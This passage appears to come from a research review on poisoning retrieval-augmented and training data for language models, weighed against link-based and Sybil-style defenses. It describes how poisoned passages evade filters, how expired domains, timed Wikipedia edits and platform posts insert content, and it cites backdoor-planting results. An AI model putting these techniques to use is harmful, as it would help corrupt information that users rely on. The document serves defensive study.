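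Researchers have since proposed many filters that examine retrieved passages before they reach the reader. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a single-document attack and tests five defenses that act after retrieval or during answering. It assumes that the poison is already in the corpus. Such tests can show whether a system recovers from poison, but not how hard the poison is to insert.

### Clues in the test poison

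The results also depend on how researchers write the poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out that the published PoisonedRAG program starts every poisoned passage with the exact target question. A filter can then do well just by looking for the question. Planted Sybil regions with too few triangles posed the same problem.

Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published tests of defenses. They confirmed that eight used poison containing the question, and found that five others used poison with unusual length or repetition. In one of these five, word count alone separated poisoned passages from clean ones almost perfectly. Two tests had neither clue, and the remaining six did not include enough information to tell.

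They then deleted the question from the original PoisonedRAG passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93% of the passages for their target questions. RAGuard, a filter that flags unusual perplexity and suspicious similarity to the question, had missed 19% of the poisoned passages before the deletion and missed 76% afterward. A trivial detector that mainly checked for the question's exact words went from missing none to missing 88%.

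Some defenses held up better, including TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of similar passages. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its published filter on up to ten passages per question, it removed nearly 100% of the poisoned passages that included the question and 98% of those that left it out. But when they padded the short poisoned passages with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones in a test on medical texts, the share that TrustRAG's clustering stage missed rose from zero to 83%.

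They also found that 12 of the 21 tests did not report a false alarm rate at the setting the defense would use in practice. A high detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything would also catch all the poison.

The paper's own experiments were small, with 40 questions from each of four collections. The two clues predicted which collections would make detection look easy better than they predicted how a particular defense would perform. The prediction was in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defense.

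### Passages that look independent

Filters can also look for repeated copies. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* compares its groups of six differently worded passages with groups of six near-identical ones. A duplicate filter based on shared words caught all the groups of copies and none of the varied groups. A filter that compares meanings caught 98.6% of the varied groups, but also flagged 12.1% of legitimate pairs of passages on the same topic. At a stricter setting, those rates fell to 85.8% and 1.8%.

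Varying the poisoned passages also made the reader more likely to give the attacker's answer. In one test, the reader received six poisoned passages, two that supported the correct answer and two others. It gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the poisoned passages were copies and 22.8% when they were varied. But variety did not make correct answers less frequent, because the copies mostly made the reader decline to answer or give some other wrong answer. An attacker who only wants to prevent correct answers would therefore gain nothing from variety. This comparison used one reader and 500 questions.

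In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied their poisoned passages to get past filters that look for similar text. Four of the five passages support the false answer in different styles and with different reasoning. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The table compares this attack with PoisonedRAG on 100 questions, with results averaged over three language models. An attack counts as successful only if the response contains the false answer and not the correct one.

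| Defense | What it relies on | PoisonedRAG | *Divide and Doubt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | Poisoned passages resemble each other | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | Poisoned passages resemble each other | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | Poison has odd wording or matches the question too well | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | Most retrieved passages are clean | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Most retrieved passages are clean | 93% | 92% |

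The first three defenses stopped nearly all PoisonedRAG attacks because the attacker's behavior matched the assumptions behind them. They did much worse when the planted passages varied, although TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still stopped most attacks. In a separate test on one language model, removing the limits on shared wording between passages reduced the attack success rate against these two defenses from 44% to 27%, which suggests that the variety caused much of their decline in performance.

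RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG failed for a different reason. The attacker could insert five passages for each question and the system read five, so every passage it read could be poisoned. Their guarantees hold only when a minority of the passages are poisoned, so these results don't contradict the theorems. They show that the defenses offer little protection when an attacker can exceed that limit.

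Chen and colleagues designed the attack with such defenses in mind, but it received no feedback from the defenses. An attacker who can test passages against a defense may do better. Kumar and Sahaym let a simulated attacker submit each document to their own detector up to 500 times with small changes, and the attacker got 97.7% of the poisoned documents past it. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that combining several defenses substantially reduced the attack's success, and that an attacker who adapted to one of them, a second ranking of the retrieved passages, regained only part of the lost success.

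### Tests without sources

These retrieval experiments vary the wording of the poisoned passages but rarely vary their source. The Sybil benchmark requires its passages to differ in vocabulary but doesn't require them to come from different websites. *ShieldRAG* (2026), a defense, likewise describes its attacker by the number of documents inserted for each question. Six passages from one new domain and six from six established newspapers would count as the same attack, although a provenance defense should treat them very differently.

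Kumar and Sahaym had to invent sources for their documents, because three of the four attacks they reproduced don't specify any. One version of their detector keeps a trust score for each source. But in their data the source label alone perfectly separated poisoned from clean documents, so they don't count the trust scores as evidence of detection. They also describe Sybil resistance as "inherited, not provided" and assume that an outside identity provider has already verified who is behind each source.

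A test that fits the premise of a provenance defense would vary how many sources the attacker controls and how much the defense already trusts them. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) comes closer by targeting the sources that a system names in its answers, such as Wikipedia and LinkedIn. The attacker uploads poisoned documents to those sites, and a filter that trusts the whole site would accept them.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents another approach, RAGOrigin, which traces a wrong answer reported by a user back to the documents that caused it. A review published with the paper praises RAGOrigin's results against attackers who adapt, but notes that the method assumes users report honestly. An attacker could report correct answers as wrong to get clean documents removed, much as Sybils could use complaints in the messaging system Ostra to cut off an honest user.

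## Link-based trust in web search and corpus building

Few of these poisoning experiments gave their documents a realistic source. Search engines have had to judge the sources of web pages since the 1990s, and much of their evidence has come from hyperlinks. This use of links is the closest match to graph-based Sybil defense. The nodes of the graph are pages or whole domains, a link passes trust to the page it points to, and an attack edge is a link from a good page to an attacker's page.

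### PageRank without a seed

PageRank scores a page by the share of time a hypothetical reader would spend there. The reader follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. Because of the jumps, every page gets a small score, *u*, even if no other page links to it.

An attacker can collect these small scores by creating pages. Suppose *k* new pages all link to one target page, which links back to each of them. In a large web, the target's score is then

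*u* × (1 + 0.85*k*) ÷ (1 − 0.85²).

With 1,000 new pages, the target scores about 3,070 times as high as a page without incoming links, even though no honest site links to the attacker.

Other formulas would not solve this problem. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) proves that any ranking that ignores a trusted set of pages gives an attacker unearned score. In the proof, the attacker copies the entire web, including its links. The result has two identical halves, and at least one of them must receive 50% or more of the total score. The links don't show which half is the original, so the high-scoring half may be the attacker's. The same problem arose with the two groups of ten friends joined by one friendship.

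### How TrustRank spreads trust

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, added a trusted seed two years before SybilGuard appeared. They relied on what they call approximate isolation: good pages seldom link to bad ones, because people who make useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. TrustRank works as follows:

1. The program looks for pages from which a reader can reach many others, by running PageRank with every link reversed.
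2. An expert inspects the best candidates, and the good ones become seeds.
3. The program divides one unit of trust equally among the seeds.
4. In each round, every page passes on 85% of its trust, in equal shares, to the pages it links to. The seeds also receive 0.15 units of fresh trust between them.
5. After 20 rounds, the program ranks the pages by their trust.

This is personalized PageRank, the calculation behind ACL, with one-way links and several seeds.

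In a web of four pages, A is the seed and B is an honest page, and they link to each other. C and D are spam pages that also link to each other. B's owner then adds a link to C. The table shows the scores once they stop changing.

| Page | Before B links to C | After B links to C |
|---|---|---|
| A, the seed | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| B, honest | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| C, spam | 0 | 0.31 |
| D, spam | 0 | 0.26 |

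A single link has put both spam pages above the seed. They pass trust only to each other, while B now sends half of its trust to C.

The example is extreme because B has only two links, but it also shows what limits the damage. A group of spam pages loses 15% of its trust in every round, so it can hold at most

trust that enters per round ÷ 0.15.

Here 0.085 units enter per round, so C and D have a combined score of 0.57. Adding a thousand more spam pages would only divide the same total among more pages. If B had 100 links, the one to C would give the attacker no more than about 6% of B's trust. As with SybilLimit, the limit depends on the attack edges and not on the number of Sybils, but a link from a highly trusted page with few other links passes on far more trust than most.

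Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that good pages sometimes link to bad ones. For example, spammers post links on unmoderated message boards. They also build "honey pots", which are useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that attract links from good pages and contain hidden links to spam.

### The test on AltaVista's index

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. The initial list of candidate seeds included spam sites. Many spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large public catalog of websites, which gave their sites enough outgoing links to do well in the first step. Gyöngyi and colleagues removed candidates that no major web directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest and kept 178. They accepted only sites run by an identifiable body, such as a university or a company, because these seemed less likely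 to deteriorate.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" ranked sites by PageRank and by TrustRank, divided each ranking into groups, and judged a sample of the sites by hand. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the five highest TrustRank groups had virtually none.

TrustRank helped much less further down the ranking. Of the sampled sites in the ten highest groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and these groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than a third of all 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them zero trust, good or not. The sample was also fairly small, with 748 usable sites, and one of TrustRank's designers decided which were spam.

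The result resembles SybilRank's first test at Tuenti, but at the opposite end of the ranking. A high TrustRank score was good evidence that a site was honest, while a low score was weak evidence either way. This may be enough for a search engine that shows ten results, but a developer who wants a large, varied training corpus also needs the sites farther down the ranking.

### How far trust should travel

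TrustRank's imaginary reader returns to a seed about every seven steps, so honest sites far from any seed get little trust. Returning less often would give those sites more trust, but it would also let spam pages accumulate more. If the reader returned every 100 steps, a group of spam pages could hold up to 100 times the trust that enters it per round, compared with about seven times in TrustRank. The length of SybilLimit's walks involved the same tradeoff.

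Farach-Colton and colleagues propose Min-PPR, which runs personalized PageRank separately from several trusted pages, gives each page the lowest of its scores, and then rescales these lowest scores to add up to one. A trusted page and its neighbors score too high in the run that starts from that page but not in the others, so taking the minimum removes most of the bias.

Min-PPR provably resists spam nearly as well as a single run of personalized PageRank, and its ranking provably stays close to that of an ordinary random walk. The second guarantee requires the honest web to mix fast, because the error is on the order of the return probability times the mixing time times log *n*, where *n* is the number of pages. With 100 million pages and a mixing time of only 10 steps, the return probability would have to be well below 1/184, ignoring constants, to keep the error small. At 1/200, spam pages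 could hold 200 times the trust that enters them.

Under the spam guarantee, each page outside the trusted set has a cost, and an attacker can't get a large share of the total score without taking over pages that make up a certain share of the total cost. The theorem proves that suitable costs exist, but not that attackers actually face them. Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest that a search engine could raise the cost of an important page by having somebody watch it. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2023), a later version of the paper, describes Min-PPR as the form of PageRank that Google uses, but this description comes from university researchers, not from a Google document.

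### Common Crawl's domain ranks

The best-documented use of link-based scores in AI data is at Common Crawl, the public web archive. According to a Mozilla report, 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of the archive (Baack, 2024, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, cited in Burns, 2026, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*).

Common Crawl has to choose which pages to fetch. An average monthly crawl covers about 3 billion pages, which contain links to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to slides by one of its engineers (Nagel 2023, *Common Crawl*). The crawler used PageRank to choose addresses until 2012, then relied on lists from the search engine blekko. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality, which scores a domain by finding the shortest path of links to it from every other domain, dividing 1 by the number of links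 in each path, and adding up the results.

Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes PageRank as vulnerable to link farms, large sets of pages created to link to one another, and harmonic centrality as harder to game. This is true of a farm that no honest site links to, but a single attack edge from a popular site can greatly raise an attacker's harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/distance over all domains that can reach the attacker's domain through links. Suppose a million domains link directly to a popular site and ten million more are two links away. The site's score is 1,000,000 + 10,000,000/2, or 6 million. If the site links to an attacker's new domain, those domains are each one link farther from the new domain than from the site, so the new domain scores about 1,000,000/2 + 10,000,000/3, or 3.8 million. The attacker would need a farm of about 3.8 million domains to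 reach that score without the link.

Unlike TrustRank, harmonic centrality also doesn't divide a site's credit among its links. The attacker could link the new domain to 1,000 others, and each would score about 2.8 million. Harmonic centrality therefore doesn't limit the number of Sybils per attack edge. The attacker's rank might rise less than these scores suggest, though, because many honest domains have similar links.

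A low rank doesn't keep a domain out of the archive, because the ranks mainly set how many addresses the crawler may take from each domain. In 2022, the limit was 35 million for the top domains and 1,000 for those ranked below 64 million or never seen before. Even an unknown domain could therefore supply up to 1,000 documents, if the crawler found them and they passed the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in their experiments. In the slides, Nagel accepts some spam in the archive as part of the web.

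In October 2017 Common Crawl's crawler collected 56 million pages from 70,000 domains of a link farm, 1.5% of that month's crawl. The limits in place in 2022 would still have allowed 1,000 addresses per domain, or 70 million pages from those domains. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains per domain and blocking the worst farms. It looks for domains with a low rank but an unusually large number of subdomains or outgoing links. One such domain, 6suqmv2.site, had 993,576 subdomains and ranked below 33 millionth place. Once the engineers identify a few members of a farm, they find others by looking for a group whose pages can all reach one another through links.

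These link farms look much more like the Sybil region in the theorems than Renren's mostly unconnected fake accounts did. Web spammers link their pages together to raise their rank, which creates clusters that a program can find. A spammer would not need those links just to get 250 documents into a corpus.

### Marketers and crawl priority

Burns, who works at Common Crawl, reports that search marketers now track these ranks, hoping to get AI systems to mention their clients. They reason that a higher rank leads to more frequent crawling, and so to a larger presence in the archive and in training data. Burns adds that one link from the core of the web may raise a domain's harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. The ranks are public, so anyone trying to raise one, including an attacker, can check whether the latest links helped.

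The later steps in this chain are plausible but unproven. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts, because the crawler obeys site owners' instructions and avoids overloading servers. Developers then remove duplicates and low-quality text, which can change the proportions again.

Links may matter more directly when an AI system searches the web to answer a question. Burns cites a marketing firm's preliminary analysis of more than two million citations, in which AI systems cited the top Google result 46% to 48% of the time and the tenth about 20% of the time. Relevant, well-written pages would probably rank well on Google and also be cited more often by AI systems, so the figures don't show that links caused the citations.

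### Votes instead of links

OpenAI used a different signal for WebText, the corpus on which it trained GPT-2 in 2019. It collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. For GPT-3, it used WebText as an example of good writing when training a filter for Common Crawl. The votes therefore also influenced the selection of pages that nobody on Reddit had linked to.

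Here the attack edge is a post with enough votes. One person with three accounts could have created one if Reddit didn't detect them. But people cast these votes before OpenAI announced the filter, so they had no reason to fake them to influence training data. A developer who used the same rule today would not have that advantage. OpenAI doesn't publish how it selects web text for its current models, so the filter is evidence only of past practice.

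### Newer scores from the web graph

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested using a site's position in the web graph to choose pretraining documents from an existing crawl. They knew of no earlier work that had done this. Their method, WebGraphMix, scores 13.9 million web hosts by betweenness, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections and compared the models' average accuracy on 23 tasks.

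| Selection of training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% |
| Highest PageRank-style scores | 39.6% |
| Half from central hosts, half from peripheral ones | 41.4% |
| Text-quality filter | 42.3% |
| Central and peripheral halves, with quality filter | 43.8% |

Choosing the hosts with the highest PageRank-style scores brought no benefit. The best mixtures took half of their text from peripheral hosts, which improved factual knowledge in particular. A defense that trusts only well-linked sites would therefore discard useful text along with the poison. These mixtures also give attackers an opening, because a new domain with almost no inbound links would be a natural candidate for the peripheral half, and text from a language model could probably pass the quality filter. Badoni and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, not security, and their main experiments include no attacker.

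*CrediBench* comes closer to a Sybil defense. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly graphs of 45 to 51 million domains from Common Crawl and trained models to predict which domains are credible. On data from December 2024, links alone gave 69% accuracy and the best text-only model reached 73%. Combining the two gave about 84%, so links contain information that the text doesn't.

That information aged badly. In a separate test, Kondrup and colleagues trained models on one month and applied them to the next:

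| Model | Accuracy in the same month | Accuracy in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Links only, trained on October | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Links only, trained on November | 74.3% | 54.0% |
| Links and text, trained on October | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| Links and text, trained on November | 81.5% | 79.2% |

Giving every domain the same label would have been right 58.9% of the time in November and 53.0% in December, so after a month the links-only models were of little or no use. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this to changes in the graph, since only 19% of all links appeared in all three months they studied. Some of that turnover probably reflects differences in which pages Common Crawl fetched each month.

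The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how well the method would detect poisoned documents. Most of the labels are for phishing sites, and a model trained only on misinformation sites scored 47% on the full test. Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links by default, much as Yu and colleagues had removed users with fewer than five. A new site set up to publish poisoned documents could easily have fewer than three links.

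Other researchers score domains without using the link graph. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) combine published lists of unreliable sites with each domain's age, popularity, fact-checks and security warnings. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) judge a domain by the articles it publishes, because a new domain has no reputation. This helps honest new sites, but the defense again relies on the text instead of the source, and an attacker controls the text completely.

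All of these are research systems. Common Crawl's documents show that link-based ranks affect what enters a widely used archive, but there is no comparable public evidence that a leading developer uses such ranks to decide which sources to trust.

### How hyperlinks differ from friendships

A friendship on a social network connects both people, but a hyperlink points one way, which helps the defender. An attacker can link to any newspaper, but TrustRank gives no credit for outgoing links. Methods that do give such credit have fared badly. HITS, a ranking method from 1999, rewards pages for linking to good pages, and Farach-Colton and colleagues cite a report that spam had made it unusable by 2007. The copies of the Open Directory among TrustRank's candidate seeds also exploited credit for outgoing links.

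One-way links also create a problem for the defender, because SybilGuard's and SybilLimit's proofs no longer apply as they stand. The proofs depend on routing tables that pair incoming links one-to-one with outgoing links, and a page with three incoming links and 100 outgoing ones can't have such a table.

Anyone can link to a page without its owner's consent, which mostly helps the attacker. SybilGuard's key exchange brings an honest user into contact with the person behind an account, but an editor who links to a useful manual may not know who published it, and honey pots depend on that. The defender also has less evidence to work with. Renren, VoteTrust and SybilEdge all used declined friend requests, but a crawler can't record an editor's decision not to link to a page.

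Hyperlinks can also remain after a domain changes owner, because they point to an address and not to a person. An attacker can therefore buy an expired domain and inherit the links made to its previous owner. Even in a sample that favored highly ranked sites, Gyöngyi and colleagues found that 96 of 1,000 no longer existed or could not be reached, although links to them still counted in the ranking. A stolen social media account also keeps its friends, but its owner is likely to notice and complain, while the former owner of an expired domain may not care.

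Finally, one node in a web graph may represent millions of publishers. In the 2021 graph that Nagel describes, the blogging services wordpress.com and blogspot.com ranked 18th and 24th by harmonic centrality, with more than five million subdomains each. Anyone can open a blog on such a service and publish under a highly ranked domain without a link from any honest site. Common Crawl also considers links to individual pages, so a new blog doesn't get the full benefit of the domain's rank. But a filter that trusts whole domains would admit an attacker's blog along with all the others.

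## Observed attempts to place content in AI corpora

An attacker can publish text by opening a blog on a popular service or buying an expired domain. The text does harm only if a crawler or retriever picks it up and it changes what a model does. Reports of real attempts often treat evidence for one of these three steps as evidence for all of them. But a website can publish millions of articles that never reach a training corpus, and a chatbot may cite an article only to call it false.

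### Expired domains in image datasets

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways to get content into real training corpora without guessing which pages a crawler would visit. They first examined ten image datasets whose maintainers, to save storage and avoid legal trouble, publish only a list of web addresses with captions or names. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, possibly years after the maintainer listed them. If a domain's registration lapses in the meantime, anybody can buy the domain and put a different image at the same address.

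The table gives the figures for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

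An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying $60 worth of domains. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but COYO-700M already had buyable domains on the day it was released, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloads these images. They counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for a dataset, which excluded ordinary web crawlers. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads. Their server returned an error each time, but they could have made it return any image.

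Researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but this is weaker evidence because they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains with at least one altered image. Most of these alterations appear to have had innocent reasons.

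The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes that let users detect a swapped image. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

A domain stays on the list when it changes hands, so the new owner inherits the trust given to the previous one, as also happens with hyperlinks. An attack edge therefore costs about as much as registering a domain.

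### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Many training corpora include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers developers regular copies. For the English edition, a program makes these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. If it copies an article before volunteers undo a malicious edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

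The program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for further uncertainty, they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of reversions take longer than that. They conservatively estimated that well-timed edits would have ended up in the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because the program copies smaller Wikipedias faster, which makes its timing more predictable.

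An attacker with a success rate of 6.5% would have to make about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles, the number that planted a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried this. Carlini and colleagues did not account for blocks or editing limits in their estimate, which they based only on the public edit history, without making any edits themselves.

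Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. But this figure assumes that the attacker has no Sybil accounts to repeat an edit after somebody reverts it. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report fixes only to image datasets.

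### The Pravda network and its links

The Pravda network is a much larger operation, and its operators did publish what they wanted to spread. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, counts 87 sites with more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. The sites mostly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media.

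Other counts of the sites are higher. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives 150, based on research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. ISD describes a central domain with dozens of subdomains, so the counts may differ partly because researchers define a site differently. A defense that limits the influence of each source would also have to define what counts as one source.

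The network was still active in early 2026. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), more than twenty of its sites spread the same unsupported story about a call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister. A program that judged the story by the number of sites that carried it would count one operation as more than twenty independent sources.

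ISD also measured something close to attack edges. Between July 2024 and July 2025, pages on 919 sites outside the network linked to its articles. ISD reviewed one page from each of the 303 sites that publish in English:

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, but not as part of an influence operation | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
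| Link only in a peripheral place, such as the comments | 5% |

The pages in the first group included articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Thirty-four of the sites in that group get more than a million visits a month.

TrustRank relied on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. By that standard, 919 linking sites are few, since the web has tens of millions of domains and the network needed millions of articles to attract those links. About 5% of the reviewed sites were Russian state outlets or similar, so links from them are not attack edges. But a few links from major newspapers could raise a page's rank, and a link in an article that debunks the story may count as much as one in an article that presents it as true. Publishers can tag a link so that search engines ignore it, and ISD's figures don't separate tagged links from the rest.

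Claims from the Pravda network can enter a training corpus through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A snapshot of Wikipedia doesn't contain the linked articles, but it does contain any sentences that editors based on them.

### The dispute over chatbot answers

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Some researchers call the deliberate seeding of such claims "LLM grooming". DFRLab summarized the report as showing that AI tools had incorporated millions of records from the network. A test of answers can't show this, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article it has just found, even if the article was never in its training data.

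*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) offers data voids as another explanation. These are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search turns up whatever else exists. The researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from each of two countries, producing 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, and most of the others treated it as unverified or disputed.

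Three of the prompts were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and none of the answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations of Pravda were in answers to the ten narrower prompts, five of which the researchers took from NewsGuard. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

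The study makes a good case that the first audit exaggerated how often ordinary users would see these claims. It is less convincing as evidence against deliberate manipulation. Somebody who wants to influence chatbots would do best to write about topics nobody else covers, and the resulting answers would look just like those in the study. The researchers themselves note that people can create data voids on purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that some stories spread across fringe sites until AI systems pick them up, while other operators target the systems directly. The study's small set of prompts also can't rule out some influence from training data, because a model would not cite a source for something it had learned in training.

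Later tests gave very different results, probably in large part because they asked different questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models to questions about claims from a single Russian organization under European Union sanctions.

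| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | A mix of narrow and widely debunked claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims of one sanctioned organization | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

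The tests also differ in what counts as a bad answer. GDI, for example, counts contested claims as well as false ones. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories from foreign states. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, but still challenged the stories more often than not.

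NewsGuard's broader audits cover false news claims of every kind. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the live web. Chatbots answered only 69% of the questions in 2024, so 18 ÷ 69, or 26%, of the answers they gave contained false claims. If the questions they used to decline were no harder than the rest, answering every question could therefore account for nearly half of the increase.

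Some operators clearly intend to influence AI systems. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for websites that resemble Wikipedia, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages. The company created at least three such sites, which a hosting provider later blocked. This is strong evidence of intent and some evidence of placement, but it doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

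In at least one clear case, a chatbot also relied on a site from a fake network. In 2026, NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot repeated a false figure from AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

### Pages planted as a test

A researcher who invents a claim can trace its path more easily, because no other source could have supplied it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes an early example, in which a Swedish team made up a condition called bixonimania in 2024 and published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The lead author's invented name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots began to describe the disease as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who led the project, had not expected preprints to carry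 so much weight, since anyone can post one.

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Germain describes the experiment in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the site gets little traffic, but Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

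Both tests used topics on which no honest page existed. They show that a newcomer can fill a data void at almost no cost, but they provide little evidence on whether one page could overturn a fact that thousands of other pages support.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more systematic test on ten AI search platforms. They collected 17,211 citations to find which domains each one cites. The twenty most cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of a platform's citations. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited domains. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 published a post within minutes or without visible review.

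Next, they posted articles about an invented concept, using ordinary accounts and no tricks to boost the posts. The articles contained distinctive names, phrases and numbers that the researchers could recognize in answers. Eight of the ten AI platforms cited the articles within a week, the fastest after 24 hours. In the most successful case, the planted details appeared in 65.7% of later answers. This experiment covers all three steps, at least for retrieval. However, Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that posts on the other topics mostly failed to get through, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that an attacker could reliably change any answer they chose.

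They also compared places to publish, using five pairs of similar topics with little competition. One article on a platform that the AI system often cited had more effect on citations than over 20 posts on platforms it cited less often. Forty posts on the researchers' self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

This matches the theory behind the graph defenses surprisingly well. Adding more Sybil pages had almost no effect, while one page in a trusted place had a large one. But the theory also depends on access to trusted places being scarce, and here it took only a new account. The systems seem to trust a whole publishing platform, which lets in nearly anyone. Germain's success with a personal website shows that even this limited protection can fail, perhaps because a working journalist's site already had some standing.

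### Paid placement at scale

Businesses now pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI systems will use it. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. Within an hour, one AI search platform cited a post and repeated details that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. A single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

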